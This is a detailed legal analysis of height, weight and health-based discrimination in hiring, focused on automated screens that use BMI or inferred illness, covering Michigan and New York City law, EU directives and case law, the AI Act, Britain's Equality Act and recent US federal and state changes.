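Michigan has protected height and weight since 1977, when the *Elliott-Larsen Civil Rights Act* (1976) took effect. The Act applies to employers with one or more workers, while the ADA applies only to those with 15 or more. Under the Act, an employer may not refuse to hire someone because of height or weight, or classify applicants by either in a way that "tends to deprive" them of a job.

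The Act also bars employers in Michigan from using a form or question to try to find out an applicant's height or weight, unless federal law or the state's civil rights commission permits it. The ADA leaves open whether employers may ask applicants for this information.

An employer also may not "make or keep a record" of the information. If software estimated an applicant's weight from a photograph and stored the result, the employer would have a record without having asked anyone. On a plain reading, the Act forbids this, though a court might limit the rule to information an employer gets by asking.

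An exception covers jobs in which a particular height or weight is reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. An employer can ask the commission for an exemption in advance. If it relies on the exception without an exemption, it has to prove the necessity.

A rejected applicant can complain to the commission, which can order the employer to hire the person and to pay lost wages, damages and legal fees. The applicant can also go straight to court for damages or an injunction. The Act's civil fines apply to housing violations, not hiring.

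### New York City

New York City followed in November 2023, when *Local Law No. 61* (2023) took effect. It bars employers from refusing to hire someone because of "actual or perceived" height or weight. Its rule on questions is narrower than Michigan's. It forbids forms and inquiries that express, even indirectly, a limitation or discrimination by height or weight, but doesn't clearly forbid simply asking for an applicant's height or weight.

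Employers may consider height or weight where another law requires it, or where the city's human rights commission has identified the job as one that needs it. Otherwise, an employer has a defence if it can show that the person's height or weight prevents them from doing the essential parts of the job and that no reasonable alternative would let them do it. It also has a defence if it can show that its use of height or weight is reasonably necessary for its normal operations. Employers may also offer incentives for weight management in voluntary wellness programmes.

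The NYC Commission on Human Rights has received very few complaints about height or weight. In the year to June 2024, it recorded 366 complaints of all kinds, including one claim about weight, although the new protection covered only about seven months of that year. The following year, it recorded 396 complaints, with two employment claims about height and none about weight, compared with 131 claims about disability.

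These numbers are weak evidence that the problem is rare. An applicant can go to court instead of to the commission, and someone rejected by a hidden score may not suspect that weight was involved. The commission also sends testers to check on employers, but it did not list height or weight among the subjects of those tests in either year. Of the 15,507 inquiries it received in the second year, six mentioned weight and one mentioned height, but it recorded no protected class for 13,343 of them.

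The commission can order an employer to stop a practice, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis, and its settlements can include back pay, damages and civil penalties. The cases the commission highlighted in those two years include no settlement over weight, but one over criminal records gives some idea of what an unlawful application form can cost. The GEO Group paid $10,000 in damages and $80,000 in penalties after asking applicants whether they would submit to a criminal background check.

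Other cities passed such laws before New York. In November 2023, another law firm, Phillips Nizer, reported that Michigan and six cities already protected height and weight: Binghamton, San Francisco, Santa Cruz, Washington DC, Urbana and Madison.

### When BMI is one predictor among many

These laws are easiest to apply to a published minimum or maximum height or weight. A model that predicts absence may instead combine BMI with twenty other predictors, and the employer may never announce a cut-off.

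Suppose such a model adds 3 hours of predicted absence for every BMI point above 25, and the employer rejects anyone with a total above 60 hours. Two applicants have a BMI of 31, so each gets 18 hours for body size. The first has 47 hours from other factors, for a total of 65, and would have passed with a BMI of 25. The second has 100 hours from other factors, for a total of 118, and would have been rejected at any realistic weight.

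BMI depends on both height and weight, though an employer might argue that it is neither. At 180 pounds, someone 5 feet 4 inches tall has a BMI of 30.9, and someone 5 feet 10 inches tall has a BMI of 25.8. The model would add about 15 more hours for the shorter person than for the taller one.

| What the employer does | Michigan | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a box for weight on the application form | Plainly unlawful, unless an exception applies | Unclear, because a bare question may not express a limitation |
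| Rejects the first applicant, whose BMI changed the result | Plainly covered | Plainly covered |
| Rejects the second applicant, whose BMI made no difference | Arguable, because the Act also bars classifying applicants by weight | Arguable, because the law aims to stop discrimination "playing any role" in employment |
| Rejects someone after software overestimates their weight from a photograph | Unclear, because the Act doesn't mention perceived weight | Covered, because the law includes perceived weight |
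| Uses no height or weight data, but other predictors stand in for them | Unclear | Unclear |

Even where the law covers a decision based on height or weight, the employer can try to justify it. A roofing company whose ladders hold 300 pounds has a good argument that a weight limit is reasonably necessary. That argument is poor for an employer that uses weight to forecast absence, because weight predicts absence weakly.

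Title VII is harder to use against a score like this. In *Dothard*, the Court accepted national statistics partly because a published minimum discourages people from applying, which an unannounced cut-off doesn't do. A judge could reasonably ask for the actual applicants' pass rates, which the employer holds. National statistics also can't show whom a combined score excludes.

A predictor inside a score has no pass rate of its own, so the EEOC's rule about testing each step separately doesn't neatly apply. If the applicants' lawyers obtained the model, they could run it twice, once with everyone's real BMI and once with the same BMI for everyone, and compare who passes. That would isolate the effect of BMI on each group, but a court would still have to accept that an applicant can challenge a single predictor.

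### The case for and against protecting weight

Supporters of these laws rely first on evidence of bias. HR Brew's *Legislative lowdown* (2023) cites studies in which overweight women faced bias at work and tended to earn less than women of normal weight. The New York City Council (2023) said that body-size discrimination keeps people out of jobs and housing and contributes to worse medical care. A weight law also closes a gap in disability law. A heavy applicant in Michigan can bring a claim without having a physiological disorder, and only has to show that the employer rejected them because of their weight.

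The main objection in principle to protecting weight, found in *Cox*, is that people can control it and the law should protect only what they can't change. Discrimination law has never followed that principle consistently. Title VII protects religion and Michigan's Act protects marital status, and people can change both. Control over weight is also limited in practice. A chance to lose weight and reapply months later, like the one BNSF gave Casey Taylor, doesn't help someone who needs the job now.

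A more practical objection is that employers bear the cost if heavier workers miss more work. That cost is real on average, and neither law has a specific exception for it. But it is small for most of the people a BMI cut-off would reject, so it is a weak reason to refuse someone a job. The objection is stronger for very small firms, which Michigan's law covers, because they have fewer people to fill in for an absent colleague.

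The low number of complaints in New York is evidence against the fear that such laws will overwhelm employers with claims. It also gives critics a reason to doubt that the laws change much, particularly for automated screens. Michigan's ban on records makes its law's effect harder to measure. An employer there could remove BMI from its model and still reject heavy applicants through proxies, and unless an exception applied, it could not keep applicants' weights to check whether this was happening.

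## What do European and other laws forbid?

The European Union has no equivalent of Michigan's law on height and weight, so applicants there must rely on several overlapping laws that each cover part of the problem. Some are directives, which member states must implement through national laws, and others are regulations, which bind employers directly. The United Kingdom, now outside the EU, has a rule against asking applicants about their health that resembles the American one but has more exceptions and weaker enforcement.

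### Disability discrimination in the EU

The European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), known as the Employment Equality Directive, bans discrimination at work based on religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation. It covers selection criteria and recruitment conditions in the public and private sectors. Unlike the ADA, it doesn't exempt employers with fewer than 15 workers, though member states may exempt their armed forces from the rules on disability and age.

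The ban covers both direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral criterion is indirectly discriminatory if it would put people with "a particular disability" at a disadvantage and the employer can't justify it. So if a screen rejects most applicants with mobility limitations, the employer couldn't defend it by showing that deaf applicants do well on it. Applicants may use statistics to prove the disadvantage, and national law may let them prove it in other ways.

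An employer can justify a criterion only if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Reducing absence is probably a legitimate aim, but a BMI cut-off is a poor way to achieve it because BMI is a weak predictor of absence.

Employers have a better argument in the directive's preamble, which says they don't have to hire anyone who is not "competent, capable and available" to perform the essential functions of the job. They could argue that someone who is often off sick is not available. But a forecast of absence is weak evidence that a particular person will be unavailable, and employers must also consider reasonable accommodation, such as different working hours.

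Once an applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the directive shifts the burden of proof to the employer, who must show that there was none. This helps applicants challenge a score that only the employer can examine, although they still have to find those first facts.

The directive has no rule against asking about health, so an employer that asks for diagnoses on its application form breaks the directive only if it uses the answers to discriminate. Member states may give applicants more protection than the directive requires. Denmark's law, for example, also bans discrimination on grounds of political affiliation and social origin, but it doesn't mention weight.

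### When obesity counts as a disability

Karsten Kaltoft looked after children in his home for the Danish municipality of Billund for about 15 years and had obesity throughout. The municipality paid for a year of fitness training. He lost weight but regained it, and the head of the childminders later made several unexpected visits to ask about his weight loss. In November 2010, the municipality dismissed him, citing a fall in the number of children. He was the only childminder to lose his job. Both sides agreed that his obesity was mentioned at a meeting about the dismissal, but they disagreed about how much it had influenced the decision.

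A Danish court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether EU law protected him. In *Case C-354/13* (2014), usually called *Kaltoft*, the Court of Justice first held that EU law contains no general ban on discrimination because of obesity. The directive's list of protected grounds is exhaustive, and courts may not extend it by analogy.

Second, obesity can amount to a disability if it involves a long-term limitation, resulting from physical, mental or psychological impairments, that may hinder the person from taking a full part in working life on equal terms with others. The judges gave the examples of reduced mobility and medical conditions that prevent someone from working or cause discomfort at work. They left it to the Danish court to decide whether Kaltoft met this test.

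The Danish government pointed out that nothing suggested he had been unable to do his job. The judges replied that a disability can hinder work without making it impossible, so his 15 years in the job didn't rule one out. They also considered it irrelevant whether he had contributed to his condition.

This differs from the rule in *Richardson*, under which an American applicant must show that a physiological disorder caused the obesity. In the EU the cause doesn't matter, but the applicant must show an effect on working life. That can be awkward, because evidence that weight hinders their work may also help the employer argue that they can't do the job. The applicant would have to show that they could do it with reasonable accommodation.

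A BMI figure can't show who is protected. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/13* (2014) records that the court's adviser, Advocate General Jääskinen, had concluded that morbid obesity may be a disability. Agence Europe's *Obesity can constitute disability at work* reported that he wanted to use BMI to define how severe obesity must be for the law to cover it, and that the judges declined. An applicant with a BMI of 31 and chronic knee pain may therefore have a disability, while one with a BMI of 42 and no limitation does not. An employer that rejects everyone above 30 will reject some applicants with disabilities and some without, and won't be able to tell them apart from its own data.

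A healthy applicant rejected because an employer fears a future illness would probably struggle to win a disability discrimination claim in the EU too. Someone like Ronald Shell, who reported no medical conditions, probably wouldn't have the limitation that *Kaltoft* requires. But a BMI cut-off can disadvantage people with other disabilities. A wheelchair user with a BMI of 32 could argue that the cut-off excludes people with limited mobility more often than others, without having to claim that obesity is a disability.

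### A minimum height for Greek police

A height requirement can lead to a claim of sex discrimination in the EU, as one did in Alabama. In 2007, Greece required everyone applying to its police schools to be at least 1.70 metres (about 5 feet 7 inches) tall without shoes. Maria-Eleni Kalliri was 1.68 metres tall, and her local police station returned her application.

In *Kalliri* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied a separate directive on equal treatment of men and women. The minimum height of 1.70 metres applied to everyone alike, so it wasn't direct discrimination. But the Greek court had found that far more women than men are shorter than that, which made the rule indirect discrimination unless Greece could justify it. The Court of Justice didn't calculate an impact ratio or apply anything like the four-fifths rule.

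Greece argued that police officers need certain physical attributes. The judges accepted that an effective police force is a legitimate aim, but gave several reasons for doubting the rule:

- Some police work, such as directing traffic, doesn't clearly need much physical force.
- Even where the work does need physical ability, shorter people don't necessarily lack it.
- Until 2003, Greece had accepted women of 1.65 metres into the same schools, and Kalliri said that its armed forces and coast guard accepted women of 1.60 metres.
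- The police could test candidates' physical ability directly, which would disadvantage women less.

The last point closely resembles the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Dothard*. An employer that uses BMI to predict absence cannot test applicants for future absence directly, so a court would have to consider whether the prediction is accurate enough to justify the harm.

### Health data and consent

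The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts what employers may do with applicants' data, whether or not they discriminate. Article 9 restricts the use of health data, and Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

Under Article 9, an employer needs a recognised legal ground for putting a diagnosis into a model. The simplest ground is the applicant's consent, which an employer could request with a tick-box, but consent must be freely given. An applicant who believes they will lose the job if they refuse has little real choice.

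An employer could promise to treat applicants who refuse to give health data the same as everyone else. To keep that promise, it would need a version of the model that works without that data and doesn't penalise missing answers. If that version works well enough for those who refuse, the employer will struggle to explain why it needs the other applicants' diagnoses. If it works much worse, the employer will judge those who refuse less accurately, and the promise of equal treatment is doubtful.

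Article 22 restricts decisions that are *solely* automated, such as when software rejects applicants and nobody looks at the result. An employer may try to avoid the restriction by having a recruiter approve each rejection. The claim that a person made the decision would be weak if the recruiter approved 500 rejections in ten minutes without opening an application. It would be stronger if the recruiter read each application, knew what the score was based on and sometimes overruled it.

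### The ban on inferring health for platform work

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) expressly forbids digital labour platforms from using personal data to infer illness. These platforms are companies that organise work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Many couriers and drivers find work this way. Member states had to put the directive into national law by December 2, 2026.

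Article 7 of the EU's Platform Work Directive bars a platform's automated systems from processing any personal data to infer a person's disability or state of health, including chronic disease. They also may not process data on a person's emotional or psychological state. The ban applies from the start of recruitment and protects self-employed workers as well as employees. It also covers systems that only support a decision, so a platform can't avoid it by having a person approve each rejection.

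A platform in the EU that used a model like the one Nath and colleagues built on courier records would probably break this rule, because a manager would usually have to enter a disease for each applicant. Software that estimated the probability of depression from a video interview would be an even clearer breach.

A model trained on sick leave would raise much the same question as in the United States. But the directive doesn't depend on whether anyone has questioned or medically examined the applicant, so two of an American employer's best defences would be irrelevant. The dispute would be about whether a forecast of sick leave is an inference about health. The platform could argue that the model predicts hours of work and not health, but that would be a hard argument to make. A platform that trained its model on total absences would have a stronger defence.

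Before recruitment begins, platforms must also tell applicants about any automated system they will use in it. If the system makes or supports decisions, platforms must disclose the categories of data, the main parameters and their relative importance. An applicant would therefore learn in advance if a gap between jobs counts heavily. The directive also gives people who perform platform work a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but that right, unlike the ban on inferring health, doesn't expressly extend to applicants.

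Data protection authorities enforce these rules, with fines up to the maximum for the most serious breaches of the GDPR. National courts must also be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. This would help an applicant who suspects that a model uses a proxy for health but can't inspect it. These rules don't apply to an ordinary warehouse or hospital that hires its own staff.

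### The AI Act's duties and new dates

The EU's 2024 AI Act doesn't ban health predictors in recruitment, but it classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and imposes duties on the companies that supply and use such systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment among the fields in Annex III, which identifies high-risk uses.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on July 27 and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in Annex III. According to its preamble, it did so because technical standards were late and many member states had not yet set up the necessary authorities. A vendor selling a recruitment model in December 2026 therefore doesn't yet have to comply with the high-risk duties, although the GDPR and the discrimination directives already apply.

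Several of the postponed duties would affect a model that predicts absence:

- The data used to train and test the model must meet quality criteria. A table with 36 workers and a single row for cancer would be a poor basis for scoring applicants across Europe.
- The supplier must have ways of detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.
- The technical documentation must contain enough information for the authorities to assess whether the system complies. An assessor could then notice, for instance, that a predictor such as the reason for absence isn't available for applicants.
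- The supplier must manage risks, run a quality management system and have the model's conformity assessed.

The documentation could also help people who bring discrimination claims. National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain it through the authority that supervises AI products, which must request it from the supplier or employer if necessary. Applicants themselves don't have this right.

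These duties will not apply to many systems already on the market. The Act will cover a system that was on the market before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The relevant date is when the supplier first sold that type and model. If a vendor sold an absence model to one employer in November 2027, it could sell the same model to 200 others in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, so the rules would eventually cover a public hospital's software even if they did not cover the same software at a private hospital.

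The regulation leaves room for argument about what counts as a significant change. If a vendor retrained its model every year on new attendance records without altering the software, it could claim that the design was the same. A rejected applicant could reply that the rule for scoring people had changed.

### Using health data to look for bias

The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to check a screen for bias against disabled applicants. The new Article 4a of the AI Act lets suppliers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as health data, to detect and correct bias. Before the change, only suppliers of high-risk systems could do this. The new permission doesn't depend on the postponed duties, so companies can use it now.

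The processing must be strictly necessary, and the company must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must restrict access, protect the data with measures such as replacing names with codes, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

Some of these conditions will be awkward in practice. An employer might know which applicants are disabled, while its vendor has the model and the expertise to test it. Since other parties aren't allowed access to the data, the employer couldn't send the vendor a list of disabled applicants. It would have to run the test itself, perhaps with software from the vendor.

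Article 4a could also permit the repair described earlier, in which every applicant gets the average value for illness. But the company would have to delete the health data afterwards, so it might need to collect them again before retraining the model.

The permission has a narrow purpose. It doesn't let an employer use a diagnosis to predict absence, and it doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions about disability. Employers that only use a system have no duty under the article to look for bias.

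### Health questions in Britain

Section 60 of the *Equality Act 2010* bars employers from asking about an applicant's health before they offer the person work. It treats disability as an aspect of health, and an offer may be conditional. The section applies in England, Wales and Scotland but not in Northern Ireland. The text in force in April 2026 allows questions that are necessary for any of the following purposes:

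- to find out whether the applicant can take part in an interview or test, or needs an adjustment to do so
- to find out whether the applicant can carry out a function that is intrinsic to the job
- to monitor the diversity of applicants
- to take positive action for disabled people
- to confirm that the applicant has a particular disability, if the job genuinely requires it

A separate exception covers vetting for national security.

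The second exception is the main difference from the American rule on what employers may ask. The government's explanatory notes to the *Equality Act 2010* give the example of a warehouse job that involves lifting heavy items by hand. The employer may ask an applicant about his health to find out whether he can do the lifting, with reasonable adjustments if he needs them. A US employer could ask him whether he can lift the items, or have him lift one, but could not ask whether he has back problems.

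An employer might argue that this exception allows questions about sick leave, because attendance is intrinsic to every job. The argument is weak because the question must be necessary to establish whether someone *can* attend, and last year's sick days don't establish whether they can attend this year. Accepting the argument would also allow the question for every job, which would remove most of the ban's effect.

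The third exception lets British employers ask applicants about disability to monitor diversity, and then compare how many disabled and non-disabled applicants pass a screen. US employers can do this only in a limited form. The exception covers only questions necessary for monitoring, so it wouldn't protect an employer that asked about disability to get data for its scoring model.

British employers with no jobs to offer yet can also choose a pool of successful applicants and ask them health questions before making any offers. For example, a retailer that selects 300 people in September for Christmas jobs it can't yet offer may ask all 300 about their health before deciding whom to hire. In the United States, it would have to make real offers first.

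Section 60 is less clear about information that an employer gets without asking. The ADA bans medical examinations as well as inquiries, but section 60 only forbids employers to "ask about the health of the applicant". An employer that weighs applicants, or uses software to estimate their BMI from a photograph, can argue that it hasn't asked them anything. But the section isn't limited to questions put to the applicant, so on a plain reading it also covers asking a former employer about an applicant's illness.

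### Who can enforce the British rule

An applicant can't sue just because a form asks about sick days. Only the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that enforces equality law in Britain, can take action over the question itself. The explanatory notes suggest that it might investigate if a large employer seemed to be asking forbidden questions routinely.

The applicant can sue if the employer uses an answer about health to discriminate, and section 60 makes the claim easier to prove. When a disabled applicant claims direct discrimination on this basis, the tribunal must treat the details of the complaint as facts from which it could find discrimination. The employer must then show that it did not discriminate.

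Suppose an online form asks about sick leave, an applicant with epilepsy reports 14 days, and the employer rejects her because her automated score is below the cut-off. The employer could run the model again without her answer about sick leave. If her score were still below the cut-off, that would be good evidence that the answer made no difference to the rejection. If the employer had not kept that version of the model, it might be unable to explain why it rejected her.

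The easier route applies only to claims of direct disability discrimination. A man without a disability who lost the job because of his answer would have no such claim, but in several US circuits he could challenge the question itself.

### The rules compared

| Law | What it forbids before an offer | Main limit on its protection |
|---|---|---|
| ADA (United States) | Disability-related questions and medical examinations, even if they relate to the job; unjustified criteria that screen out disabled people | It is unsettled whether a model that infers illness makes an inquiry |
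| Employment Equality Directive (EU) | Selection criteria that discriminate against disabled people without justification | It has no ban on health questions, and obesity without a limitation is not a disability |
| Directives on equal treatment of men and women (EU) | Height rules that exclude far more women than men without justification | They don't protect height or weight as such |
| GDPR (EU) | Using health data without a legal ground; solely automated decisions, with exceptions | An employer may try to rely on consent or on a recruiter's approval |
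| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Using automated systems to infer health or disability | It covers only digital labour platforms, and works through national laws due by December 2, 2026 |
| AI Act (EU) | No health predictor as such; it regulates how companies build and use recruitment systems | Most duties start on December 2, 2027, and unchanged older systems are largely exempt |
| Equality Act, section 60 (Britain) | Questions about health, except for listed purposes | Applicants can't sue over the question alone |

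## Which US rules address automated hiring, and who enforces them?

Congress has passed no law specifically on automated hiring, as Mills noted in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). An applicant rejected by software must therefore rely on general statutes such as the ADA and Title VII, or on newer state and city rules. The EEOC enforces the ADA and Title VII against private employers. But since January 2025 it has withdrawn its advice on hiring software and stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases, which leaves more of the enforcement to states and to applicants who sue.

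### The EEOC's 2022 advice

On May 12, 2022, the EEOC published its advice on disability and hiring software, *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software*. The Justice Department, which enforces the ADA against state and local government employers, issued parallel guidance. The EEOC described three common ways employers can violate the ADA with such software.

One way an employer can violate the ADA is to refuse a reasonable accommodation. An applicant with limited use of her hands may do badly on a timed test that needs a keyboard, even if she knows the material. If she tells the employer about the problem, it must offer another format, such as spoken answers, unless that would involve significant difficulty or expense. She doesn't have to mention the ADA. If she tells the software vendor instead and the vendor does nothing, the employer is probably still responsible, even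 if it never heard about the request.

Another is to screen out someone who could do the job. The EEOC's example is a chatbot that rejects everyone with a significant gap in employment, including people who stopped working for medical treatment. A work gap also served as a proxy for illness in the invented workforce described earlier.

The EEOC warned employers not to rely on a vendor's assurance that its product is "validated", meaning that evidence shows it measures or predicts something important for the job. A video game that tests memory may be accurate for most people, but a blind applicant with an excellent memory may still fail it. Someone with post-traumatic stress disorder may score badly on a test of the ability to ignore distractions but work well with noise-cancelling headphones.

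A claim that software is "bias-free" usually means that the vendor compared average results by race or sex and adjusted the software. This method can't rule out disability bias, because a disability may lower one person's score even if other disabled people score well.

The third kind of violation is making a medical inquiry before a job offer. The EEOC said an employer would break this rule by using a tool "that could be used to identify an applicant's medical conditions". This was the closest the agency came to deciding whether inferring a condition counts as an inquiry. Read literally, the quoted wording covers software that estimates the probability of depression from a video interview.

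But the EEOC also said that a personality test may ask whether friends describe the applicant as "generally optimistic", even if the answer has some connection with mental illness. (An applicant with major depression who answers no and loses the job may still have a screen-out claim.) The EEOC didn't discuss models trained on sick leave, which fall somewhere between these two examples.

### What the removal changed

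The EEOC took the document off its website in January 2025. This didn't make any hiring practice lawful, because the document had no legal force. The EEOC had described it as applying principles already in the ADA, its regulations and earlier guidance, all of which are still in place.

Applicants who claim that a model makes a medical inquiry can no longer cite the passage on identifying medical conditions as the agency's current view. A judge could still read the passage, but would have less reason to give it weight. Employers lost a list of questions to ask vendors, including whether any trait the software measures is correlated with particular disabilities.

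### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority, according to Mills. The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate-impact theory, Bloomberg Government reported in *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department also rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, the law on discrimination in federally funded programmes.

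The fullest legal argument for the retreat is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, wrote the opinion after the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, requested it in February. It argues that employers will start making decisions by race to avoid lawsuits over unequal results. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that the city had violated Title VII's ban on disparate treatment.

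The Constitution doesn't let the government push employers into race discrimination, so the office reads Title VII's disparate-impact rule narrowly, as a way of detecting discrimination that was probably intentional. On this reading:

- The employer only has to show that its practice is a rational, convenient or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose.
- The applicant has to prove that this particular practice caused the gap between groups.
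- The applicant also has to identify an alternative that would have less disparate impact and work equally well, taking account of its cost.

These requirements would make it much harder to challenge a BMI cut-off of 30 as race discrimination. Based on national figures, the cut-off would probably fail the four-fifths test for Black applicants, and the employer would traditionally have to prove that it was job-related and necessary. On the office's reading, the employer might be able to defend it by pointing to the small average difference in absence between heavier and lighter workers. The applicant's best reply would be to propose an alternative, such as asking everyone about total absences. BMI is such a weak predictor that the alternative wouldn't have to be very good to match it.

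The office's reading is hard to reconcile with some of the law it interprets. Title VII requires the employer to prove that a requirement is job-related, but the office presumes that many common requirements are, including a high school diploma. The diploma requirement in *Griggs* failed because it was not significantly related to job performance. An applicant could still rebut the office's presumption, but would have to produce the evidence that the Supreme Court expected from the employer in *Griggs*.

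Lawyers disagree about whom the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. Both say it isn't a court ruling. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* explains that applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves unless courts decide otherwise.

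In the opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel also condemns the 1978 selection guidelines, partly for the paperwork they require. It counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of validation study. The EEOC sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House in October 2026.

The Supreme Court may soon add to this, having agreed on October 19, 2026, to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a case about admissions to four selective middle schools in Maryland. Parents say the school district designed a race-neutral policy to admit fewer Asian American children. The case was dismissed because these children were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The justices will decide whether plaintiffs like these parents must prove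 an "aggregate disparate impact" on their group (quoted in Somin, 2026, *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*).

Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect employment law. But the parents allege intentional discrimination, so the Court can rule on their case without deciding whether an employer is liable for effects it didn't intend. If they win, intent would become easier to prove without group statistics.

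### Whether the ADA is affected

None of these actions changes the text of the ADA. The ban on medical questions before an offer doesn't depend on how a question affects any group, so the dispute over disparate impact barely affects it. The screen-out clause is closer to disparate impact, but Congress wrote it into the statute, and it protects a single disabled person as well as a group. Rescinding the selection guidelines wouldn't change these protections either, because the guidelines don't apply to disability.

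The Office of Legal Counsel's constitutional argument also fits disability poorly. It covers only Title VII and expressly leaves age discrimination aside because age is not a "suspect class". Courts apply their strictest review when the government treats people differently based on a suspect classification such as race. Disability isn't a suspect class either. New Haven's dilemma doesn't arise under the ADA, since people without disabilities can't use it to sue an employer for favouring disabled people.

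An employer's reason for dropping a BMI cut-off could therefore matter. The office would regard dropping it to change the racial balance of recruits as intentional race discrimination, but its argument gives nobody a claim if the employer drops the cut-off because it excludes people with mobility limitations. The employer could also avoid the problem if its reason were that the cut-off predicts absence badly.

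Employers may still try to cite the opinion in ADA cases, because the ADA, like Title VII, uses the test of job-relatedness and business necessity. If a court accepted that a practice only has to be helpful to count as necessary, employers could more easily defend a BMI cut-off against a disabled applicant. But the office lowered the standard to avoid a constitutional problem about race, which a disability case doesn't raise. Unlike Title VII, the ADA also requires the employer to show that a reasonable accommodation wouldn't solve the problem.

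The greater risk for disabled applicants is weaker enforcement. An agency ordered to give disparate impact cases low priority might also give low priority to a screen-out case on behalf of hundreds of applicants. Each applicant could still sue, but would first have to file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days, or 300 days if a state or local discrimination law also covers the employer.

### What states and cities require

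Several states and New York City have rules of their own on automated hiring.

| Rule | Does it cover disability? | Notice to applicants | Testing for bias | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 5, 2023 | No, the audits cover race and sex | Yes, in advance | Independent audit every year | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |
| Illinois's HB 3773, from January 1, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not required | Department of Human Rights |
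| Connecticut's SB 5, from October 1, 2026 | Yes, through the state's discrimination laws | Fuller notice from October 1, 2027 | Not required, but may help an employer's defence | Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 1, 2027 | Yes, through the state's discrimination laws | Yes, before use and after a rejection | Not required | Attorney general |

California deals most directly with medical inquiries. Under regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025, an automated test, question or puzzle game that elicits information about a disability may be an unlawful medical inquiry. This helps an applicant tested with a game that measures reaction times. The rule is less clearly useful against a model that infers illness from a résumé, because the applicant hasn't answered anything. In January 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency issued more general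 guidance that applies the state's existing discrimination law to automated tools.

Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, according to Mills. Applicants there don't depend on the federal government's view of disparate impact.

New York City is the only one of the four in the table to require testing, but its audits wouldn't reveal most of the problems with an absence model. The city bans discrimination by disability, height and weight, yet an employer could pass the audit with a model that rejects most applicants who have diabetes. The city also makes employers calculate results by race, while the Justice Department argues that worrying about such results leads employers to discriminate. An employer may now be less sure what it can do about a bad result, although calculating the results is not itself discrimination.

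A first violation can cost an employer up to $500, according to Mills, and later ones cost $500 to $1,500 apiece. Each day of use counts as a separate violation. Thirty days of unlawful use could therefore cost up to

500 + 29 × 1,500 = $44,000

According to Mills, the state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement had been "ineffective" from July 2023 to June 2025, citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the audits employers had posted. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

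### Colorado's new act

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required employers to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on May 14. The new act drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). A pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI might delay the new act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

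The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, mainly requires employers to give applicants information. An employer must tell applicants that it uses an automated system in its decisions. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. Someone who suspects she was rejected because of an absence forecast could learn that the system used her employment history or data from a broker. The employer may withhold trade secrets but must tell her if it does.

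She can also correct inaccurate personal data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If she typed the wrong weight into a form, she could have it changed. If software overestimated her weight from a photograph, the employer could refuse to change it, arguing that the estimate is a prediction.

Finally, she can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the system, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than default to the score. With an absence model, for example, the reviewer might read her explanation that a two-year gap was for a degree.

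The act has no rule on medical inquiries, and it exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. An employer that rejects applicants by sorting a spreadsheet by BMI may therefore not have to notify them under the act, while one that uses BMI in a machine-learning model would have to. The simpler method is no more accurate, so the exemption makes little sense for this kind of screening.

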